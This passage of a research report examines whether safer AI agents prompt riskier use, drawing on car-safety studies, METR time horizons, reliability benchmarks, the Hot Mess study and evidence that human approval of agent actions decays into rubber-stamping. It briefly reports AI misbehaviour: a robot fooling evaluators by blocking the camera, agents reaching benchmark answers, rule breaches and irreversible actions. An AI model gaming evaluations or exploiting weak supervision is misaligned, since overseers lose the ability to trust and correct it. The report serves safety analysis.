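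The total number of crashes rose at first because hardly anyone had flown before, but the risk on a single flight probably fell the whole time. The number of flights had no cap and kept growing, but there was a limit to how much anyone could gain by making a given flight more dangerous.

In motor racing, by contrast, a driver who goes slightly faster has a noticeably better chance of winning, so fear of a crash always keeps drivers from going as fast as they would like. Trammell reports that the evidence for strong risk compensation is especially good in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Heroin may be another example. It kills fewer people than alcohol, partly because its dangers put most people off. If it were only as harmful as alcohol, it might become more popular and kill more people.

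The comparison with prices also works for ordinary accidents, which don't end the world. People respond to lower risk by doing more of the risky activity, and this response is strong where danger is the main thing stopping them. Suppose people make four times as many trips whenever the cost of a trip halves, and that cost includes the risk of an accident. If the risk is the whole cost, halving it leads to four times as many trips and twice as many accidents. If the risk is only a tenth of the cost, halving it lowers the cost of a trip by 5 percent, so people make about 11 percent more trips and accidents fall by about 45 percent.

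It is unclear which case AI resembles. In 2024 Trammell guessed that safety concerns were not yet holding developers back much, so safety improvements could do little to make them less cautious. He thought this could change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. A reader replied that the world might never hold back, in which case safety work would be purely good. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview shows that some developers now do hold back, although Anthropic was worried about misuse. Firms that employ people to check an AI agent's work are also holding back, in their case because of errors, so a more reliable agent removes one of their main reasons for caution.

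Trammell therefore favors safety work that makes moderate use safer without making the most dangerous use more attractive. Better software for checking refunds, for example, would prevent errors in the work the retailer's agent already does, but would give the retailer no new reason to let the agent order stock.

### When people overrate a system

The discussion so far assumes that the operator knows how safe the system is. Suppose instead that the retailer's tests show an error rate of 1 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. The retailer gives the agent more authority, expecting to lose $80,000 a month, but loses $400,000. This is a bad decision even if the retailer pays for every error itself.

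Trammell considers a developer that believes a system has had twice as much safety work as it has. The developer chooses C = 2S − k, which makes the probability of survival exp(k/S − 2). With k = 1 and S = 2, that probability is 22 percent, compared with 61 percent if the developer's belief were accurate. The true expected value is 0.89, less than the developer would get by not using the system.

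A developer that judges the risk correctly can't lose from a safety improvement, because it can always leave its level of use unchanged. But a safety improvement can hurt an overconfident developer. When true safety rises from 0.5 to 1, the overconfident developer starts using a system it should not use, and its true expected value falls from 1 to 0.74.

Capping use limits the damage. With use capped at 3, the overconfident developer reaches the cap when S is 2, and its survival is then lowest, at 22 percent. A developer that judges correctly reaches the cap when S is 4, and its survival never falls below 47 percent. Once S reaches 4, both developers are at the cap, so they are equally safe.

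Always overrating safety by the same factor makes the outcome worse but doesn't change whether safety work helps or backfires. Overrating an improvement in safety can change that. If safety doubles and the developer thinks it has quadrupled, use will grow faster than it would under a correct estimate. Other things being equal, Trammell therefore suggests preferring safety work that people underrate.

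People can overrate an AI system in many ways. Guest and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but put its hand between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A method can also work well on present systems but fail on later ones, leaving people too confident in both. Some companies may do safety work mainly to improve their reputations.

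Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have done some good by not using existing methods to fix the bad behaviour of its Bing chatbot, Sydney. The chatbot did little harm and made more people aware of the problem, while a fix might have hidden the problem without working on more capable systems. Applying this argument widely is risky, since it could justify leaving almost any minor fault alone. Their other suggestions are easier to accept. Outside auditors should assess high-risk systems, because auditors have less reason than the developer to find a system safe. Developers should also keep models on their own servers, where they can restrict or withdraw a system that turns out worse than they expected.

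Overrating a system is more dangerous when many operators decide separately. If ten firms estimate the same system's error rate, the firm with the most optimistic estimate is likely to give the system more authority first, even if the average estimate is about right. One reader of Trammell's post made a similar point about AI developers, and argued that much current safety research is useful because it helps people agree about the risk.

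### Car safety and the Peltzman effect

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices.

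The economist Sam Peltzman disagreed. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he found that other effects had almost completely cancelled the benefit. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. One would expect this if drivers felt safer and took more risks. Some of the harm therefore fell on people outside the car.

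Economists now call risk compensation the Peltzman effect, but Peltzman's explanation had two parts. Drivers took more risks in response to the safety devices, and some people would have bought safer cars without any rules. Only the first part is risk compensation. The second means the rules achieved less than they seemed to.

Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and the new designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Peltzman had instead relied on trends in published death figures and their relation to economic and other conditions. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour*, also used figures over time and found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the devices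 seemed much larger.

*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) used data on individual drivers to study airbags and antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have these devices, which should have made the devices look more effective than they were. Even so, the study found no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had responded to the added safety by driving faster. Finding no significant effect does not prove that the devices had none.

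Two of the same researchers, Maheshri and Winston (2026), later compared ways of studying seat belts in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. They report that crash tests and studies of police accident reports show belts reducing deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of US states that made belts compulsory show a reduction of around 10 percent. They think the first two methods exaggerate the benefit because crash tests leave out how people drive and police reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash.

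Part of this gap may have a simpler cause. Suppose a belt halves the wearer's risk of death, and a new law raises the share of people wearing one from 50 to 70 percent. Total deaths would fall by only about 13 percent even if nobody drove differently, because the law doesn't change the risk for people who already wore belts or still don't. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies measure different things, but they don't think this explains the contrast. Careful drivers are also more likely to wear belts, which would make belts look more effective in police reports even without risk compensation.

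The most relevant study for AI, *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026), covers driver-assistance systems, which use AI to brake in an emergency or warn that the car is leaving its lane, while a person still drives. The researchers linked every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 to police accident reports. Carmakers often put the systems in the expensive version of a model first. For example, the top version of the Acura MDX had them from 2015, the middle version from 2018, and the basic version not at all during the study. This let the researchers compare very similar cars with and without the systems.

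Cars with driver assistance had 14 percent fewer single-vehicle accidents and 11 percent fewer multi-vehicle accidents. They also had about a third fewer fatal single-vehicle accidents. The estimated difference in fatal multi-vehicle accidents was close to zero but very uncertain, ranging from 22 percent fewer to 28 percent more.

These figures include the effects of any change in how people drove and, because they count accidents per vehicle rather than per mile, of any extra driving. Safer drivers might have chosen the better-equipped cars, but Maheshri and colleagues found only small differences between the buyers, and the drivers' crash rates had followed similar trends before they switched. Any extra risks drivers took because of the systems did not cancel the benefit.

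Across all these studies, compensation seems to be real but usually partial, as Trammell also expects in practice. People must respond to risk to some extent, since they would surely drive more carefully if a metal spike pointed at their chest from the steering wheel. But cars may be a poor guide to how large compensation could be with AI. Someone with a safer car can drive faster or further, but has limited time to drive and risks their own life in a crash. A firm with a more reliable agent can run thousands of copies and give them access to new accounts, and other people may bear the harm from their errors.

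Total harm can also rise for reasons unrelated to compensation. Road deaths in Texas increased by 19.5 percent over the period of the driver-assistance study, largely because people drove about 20 percent more miles. Maheshri and colleagues estimate that the new systems alone would have reduced deaths by 1.9 percent. The systems can't have caused most of the extra driving, because about 85 percent of registered vehicles still didn't have them at the end of the study.

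## Whether errors shrink as fast as tasks grow

People tend to give a more reliable agent longer jobs, and a longer job has more places to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a single wrong step ruins the job, it will finish a 70-step job about half the time, because 0.99 to the 70th power is about 0.49. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step, getting 99.9 percent right, has about the same chance of finishing a job ten times as long.

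The same sum gives the longest job an agent can do at other rates of success:

| Errors per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that must succeed 99 percent of the time can only take on jobs about one-seventieth as long as it could if it were allowed to fail half the time. A firm that can tolerate failed drafts may therefore get much more work out of a model than a firm that uses the same model to run payments.

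### Why the sum can mislead

The table assumes that every step carries the same risk and that the agent never corrects a mistake, but real mistakes tend to cluster. An agent might make no errors on nine jobs out of ten, then get 10 percent of its steps wrong on the tenth because it misunderstood the request. Its average error rate is still 1 percent, yet it finishes about 90 percent of its 70-step jobs, instead of the half it would finish if its errors were spread evenly. It makes as many errors in total, so clustering makes the agent more useful but not necessarily safer. Clustering may help supervisors, though, because seven mistakes are easier to notice in one job than spread across seven.

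Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent errs on 1 percent of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1 percent of its steps stay wrong, and it can finish the 700-step job about half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the AI testing organisation METR, attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can finish mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

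An agent's ability to correct its mistakes helps much less when an error takes effect at once. An agent can rewrite faulty code before anyone runs it, but it can't recall a payment or restore a database that has no backup. The length of the tasks agents can finish may therefore grow faster than their rate of irreversible errors falls.

### How long a task models can finish

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each AI model six times on every task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the length at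 which the predicted success rate is 80 percent. Both horizons are measured in human time, and the model itself is usually several times faster.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

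If the work week is a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, it is about 17 times GPT-5's. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons follow very similar trends, so a rough estimate of the current 80 percent horizon is seven hours.

GPT-5's two figures also show that its errors were not independent. If the risk of failure had been the same for every minute of work, a 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80 percent horizon of about 44 minutes, but the actual figure was 25. The likely reason, according to METR, is that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm can learn which tasks a model always fails and stop assigning them. The mixed tasks are harder to manage, since a successful trial does not mean the next run will work.

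For accidents, the most useful figure would be the horizon at 99 percent success or higher. METR does not report one, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. Extending the same kind of curve through GPT-5's two figures gives a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong by a large factor, but it shows that a horizon of hours may be a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right nearly every time.

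### What longer horizons mean for the number of failures

A longer horizon means fewer failures on tasks of a given length, but users may not see fewer failures overall, because they may choose longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, Opus 4.5 would fail about 13 percent of one-hour tasks and Opus 4.6 about 6 percent. A firm that switched to Opus 4.6 and moved from one-hour tasks to 2.4-hour tasks would have the same 13 percent failure rate as before.

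The horizon also doesn't measure how many times a task is done. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could divide them up. A bank that runs a short, simple task ten million times a year may have far more accidents than a laboratory that gives an agent one very long task, but METR's chart would not show the difference.

The estimates are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the rate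 of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves.

Multiplying task length by ten can also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to half an hour was therefore much easier than going from half an hour to five hours. The simple calculation based on the number of steps would predict that both require the same tenfold cut in errors.

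A bigger problem with the chart is that METR's standard tasks are tidier than real work. They are self-contained and have a clear test of success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections of METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. At 80 percent success, the projected task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At a ratio of 33, a benchmark horizon of eight hours would correspond to about 15 minutes of real work.

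Other test results point in the same direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

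I don't read this as evidence that real-world errors are increasing. But a firm that used the chart to decide how much to delegate would overrate its agent, perhaps by a lot, and overrating an agent is one way an improvement can leave people worse off.

### Twelve measures of reliability

METR's horizon combines what a model can do with how regularly it does it. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure regularity separately, with twelve measures in four groups:

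| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it is right, and a score that combines the two |
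| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that require web browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, with refunds, changed bookings and cancellations. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of each instruction, and made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time.

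Accuracy rose steeply over those two years, while the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured work makes it easier to behave consistently, while open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail, though they don't rule out differences in the benchmarks themselves. The current results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* show the same pattern for newer models. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

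Most agents coped well when a tool broke, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instruction. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rate more closely, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If an agent reports 80 percent confidence on every task and is right on 80 percent of them, the match is perfect, but the reports don't help its supervisor choose which answers to check.

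### How much the reliability score shows

The overall score rises slowly partly because of how the researchers built it. Their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. An agent that improves from one success in ten to nine in ten starts and ends at 0.64, after falling to zero at five in ten. On the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds on only 16.7 percent of tasks but scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than ten of the other 14, because it fails consistently.

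This is a sensible way to separate consistency from accuracy, but accident risk depends on the number of errors. An agent that goes from failing 83 percent of its tasks to failing 20 percent makes about three quarters fewer errors, even if its reliability, measured as consistency, barely improves.

An early version of the consistency measure scored any task zero unless all five runs agreed, which made the agents look more erratic than they were. In GAIA, agents could sometimes access the answers in a file on the test computer or on websites that held copies. In the final version, the researchers fixed the measure and closed the loopholes they had found.

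Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs a separate measure, because greater capability guarantees it only in the limit of perfect accuracy, and present agents are far from that. By their formula, the lowest possible average consistency score rises from 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy to about 0.88 at 97 percent.

A model is less likely to answer a question correctly on every one of several tries than on a single try. If it has a 97 percent chance of being right each time, and the tries are independent, it will be right five times in a row only about 86 percent of the time.

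For accident risk, the relevant figure is still the 3 percent error rate on a single try, multiplied by the number of tries. The 14 percent is not the error rate on any one answer.

The 86 percent figure does show that one successful trial proves little. If the model got the question right the first time, it would still have about a one in nine chance of getting it wrong at least once in the next four tries.

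### Random and systematic errors

Some systems fail in the same way every time, and others fail differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how the balance changes with longer reasoning, harder tasks and larger models. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error-incoherence:

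error-incoherence = variance / error

If a customer is owed $100, a program that always refunds $110 has a bias of $10 and no variance. A program that refunds $90 half the time and $110 the other half has no bias, because its average is right, but it has a variance of 100. Both have a mean squared error of 100, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has an error-incoherence of 1. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers applied the same idea to the probabilities a model gives each answer.

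The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included answering science and general knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. On all of these tasks, the models gave more erratic results as they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved performance and, for most models, slightly lowered error-incoherence.

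Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models cut their bias much faster than their variance, as if they had learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

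Hägele and colleagues expect future systems to take on longer and harder tasks, and therefore to fail erratically more often than they fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents. On Anthropic's blog, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

They use "accident" slightly differently than this report does. On the day of its losses, Knight Capital's eighth server ran the same wrong function over and over. That error was almost pure bias, though nobody intended the result. A medical program that always misreads one date format would be another example. Because systematic errors can also be accidents, the variance share doesn't measure the fraction of failures that are accidents.

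### The dispute over the Hot Mess study

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, made the main criticism in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error would be variance, yet it would hardly ever be wrong. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

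An invented comparison shows how far the share and the total can diverge:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic error | 12 | 1 |
| Random error | 8 | 4 |
| Total error | 20 | 5 |
| Error-incoherence | 40% | 80% |

The large model has twice the error-incoherence of the small one, but half the random error and a quarter of the total error. Someone worried about accidents should prefer the large model for the same work.

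The researchers accepted part of the critique. In the comments, one of them agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety. They revised the blog post, which now says that both kinds of error fall as models grow and that the measure describes what errors look like rather than how often they occur.

They defended the rest, arguing that a powerful model with almost no bias would be in a much better position because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next. RobertM also thinks that coherence stays level or rises with size in most of the experiments. The researchers reply that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that the effect of task length is much more robust than the effect of size. I think they are right about task length, and that finding matters more here.

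Two further posts question what the measurements show. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the particular models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherent errors have at least three causes, each with its own remedy.

The distinction between random and systematic error still matters in practice, because repetition reduces only random error. If a model gives a wrong answer 10 percent of the time at random, asking it three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 2.8 percent. Asking again doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. In an experiment with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. But they point out that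 an agent acting in the world usually can't take an action several times and keep the average.

### From failed tasks to harm

Most of these measurements count failures, and many failures are harmless. For example, an agent that designs a useless test only wastes an afternoon. Rabanser and colleagues note that a plain success rate does not distinguish a formatting error from deleting someone's files.

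Their safety metrics come closer to measuring accident risk. On τ-bench, an AI judge looked for unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong charges or refunds, failures to check a customer's identity, and customers talking the agent out of a policy. The most recent models broke these rules much less often than older ones, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common fault. On the tracker, the least accurate agent broke a rule in 33 percent of tasks, while the six agents with the highest reliability scores did so in 1 to 6 percent.

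The overall reliability score excludes these safety results, so the main finding of slow progress does not apply to them. A fall from 33 to 2 percent would offset a sixteenfold increase in the other factors of accident risk. It also fits the falling rates of destructive actions in Anthropic's tests of its Claude models. However, not all the remaining breaches were minor, and their average seriousness varied widely even among those six agents.

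How many of the remaining errors do harm depends partly on whether someone catches them first. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews their work before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. None of the benchmarks here measures how many errors a real supervisor would catch, or how much harm the others would do. Waymo's crash record, by contrast, counts injuries on real roads.

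Benchmarks of this size also can't detect rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Their own basic test runs each agent five times on 191 tasks, for a total of 955 runs. Even if those runs were fully independent, an agent with no serious failures in the test could still fail seriously on one in every 320 tasks. At 100,000 tasks a month, that would be about 300 serious failures a month.

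## Whether supervision weakens as systems improve

Testing can't reveal very rare errors, so a firm depends on somebody noticing them in use. People may be worse at this when the system is good. Suppose a clerk checks 100 of an AI agent's actions a day. If the agent gets 5 percent of them wrong, the clerk sees about five errors a day and has good reason to read carefully. If a better agent gets 0.1 percent wrong, the clerk sees about one error every two working weeks, and on most days could approve everything unread without doing any harm.

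Weaker checking doesn't necessarily cancel the improvement. If the clerk used to catch nine errors in ten, 0.5 percent of the old agent's actions were uncaught errors. With the new agent, the figure is 0.1 percent even if the clerk stops reading. Weaker supervision brings accident risk back only if checking declines faster than errors do, or if the firm still relies on that checking when it gives the agent more dangerous work.

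### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable. But they leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. They also expect people to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

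People are bad at watching for rare events. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about AI agents, recounts experiments Norman Mackworth ran between 1948 and 1950, in which people watching for a rare signal became much worse at spotting it within the first half hour.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without practice. A pilot who flies by hand only when the autopilot disconnects gets little practice, most of it in bad conditions. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, the crew lost control, and 228 people died. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training because their operators rarely have to step in.

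The blog post also gives figures from a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which an automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem. People with the aid missed 41 percent of these problems, while people without it missed 3 percent. The comparison covers only the occasions when the aid failed, so it doesn't show that people did worse with it overall.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and to be able to take over. Endsley calls this knowledge situation awareness. Much of the appeal of automated cars is that drivers are free to turn to other tasks, but *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers who do so lose situation awareness.

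Supervision can also decline because checking is no longer worth its cost, even if people remain just as attentive. Suppose checking an action costs a firm $1 and catches 90 percent of errors, and each missed error costs $100. Checking saves money only if more than about 1.1 percent of actions are wrong. At an error rate of 1.2 percent, the firm checks every action, and missed errors cost it an average of 12 cents per action. If the error rate falls to 1 percent, the firm saves money by no longer checking, and errors cost it an average of $1 per action. Its total cost per action falls from $1.12 to $1, but its losses from accidents rise more than eightfold.

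### What happens when the automation fails

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments to test whether more automation helps people while it works and hurts them when it fails. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or reached a later stage in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

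For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by results, then used Kendall's tau to calculate how well the two rankings agreed. The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if a measure tends to rise with more automation and negative if it tends to fall.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
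| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine work and worse recovery from failure. The improvement in routine work was more consistent than the decline in recovery, and the workload result was borderline.

The pattern was stronger in six experiments where the more automated version helped to choose an action and the less automated one only supplied information. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, but the second figure is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. If the pattern holds, it would matter a lot for AI agents, which choose actions.

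These scores measure how consistently performance rose or fell, but not how much it changed. Most of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in complex workplaces, partly because they share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

The experiments also varied how much of the job the automation did, which is closer to varying its authority than its capability. They suggest that people recover less well from a failure when the system has been doing more of the job. They don't show that people supervise a system less well when it improves but its job stays the same.

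### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University varied the quality of the AI's output instead. In their experiment, described in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* describes the task as remote patient monitoring. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes highlighting the relevant vital signs, or with both.

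Participants did 53 to 67 percent better at telling emergencies from other cases with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when its predictions were most misleading.

The score can drop by more than 100 percent because it reflects a difference between two ratings. Suppose nurses without AI rate emergencies three points higher than other cases. A 60 percent improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points, while a 110 percent decline would change it to −0.3, meaning the nurses would be slightly more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

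If every prediction were either that good or that bad, the tool would still help on average as long as about two thirds of its predictions were good. But this average counts a missed emergency as no worse than a needless worry. The algorithm also got some cases wrong that nurses judged easily on their own, and nurses who used it then got those cases wrong too. A hospital that measured how well its nurses judge patients unaided would therefore overestimate how many of the algorithm's errors they would catch.

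Morey and colleagues don't attribute this to laziness. Participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Morey says that no algorithm will be perfect, so people and AI together have to be able to cope when the algorithm performs badly.

The experiment is good evidence that a person checking an AI's output is not an independent check on it. It is weaker evidence about what happens as systems improve, because each participant saw only ten cases, too few to build up much trust or lose a skill.

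### How people supervise coding agents

The best data on supervision over a longer period come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience had all actions approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions.

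Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so this may not be growing neglect. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong.

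That may well be true of many users, but the interruption rate probably exaggerates how much checking they do. In Anthropic's breakdown, only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help. Longer turns also leave more time to interrupt, so the rate per minute may not have risen. People who distrust the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start.

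Watching an agent also helps only when there is time to stop it. A user can interrupt an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but not a deletion that takes a second. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of its models' actions in other companies' software were irreversible, or 8,000 in every million. People had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Claude made these classifications without access to everything that Anthropic's customers do to check its work.

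The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold then fell somewhat while the number of users was doubling. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. The increase in the longest turns was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits changed as well as the models' abilities.

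When Anthropic's staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits the company's later remark that its staff checked in less with Claude Mythos Preview as it proved reliable. But people have less reason to intervene when work is going well, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean more missed errors.

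Later figures are less reassuring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. But a quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission checks switched off, which removes the user's chance to refuse a request.

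To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people guarding their own files would probably do better. The drop within a session is harder to dismiss, though testers who clicked through quickly may have reached more requests.

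### More code and fewer readers

Code review is an older kind of supervision, in which a second programmer reads a change before it takes effect, and it leaves records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026 the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3.

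The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and fell slightly across the company. Human checking fell much more:

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

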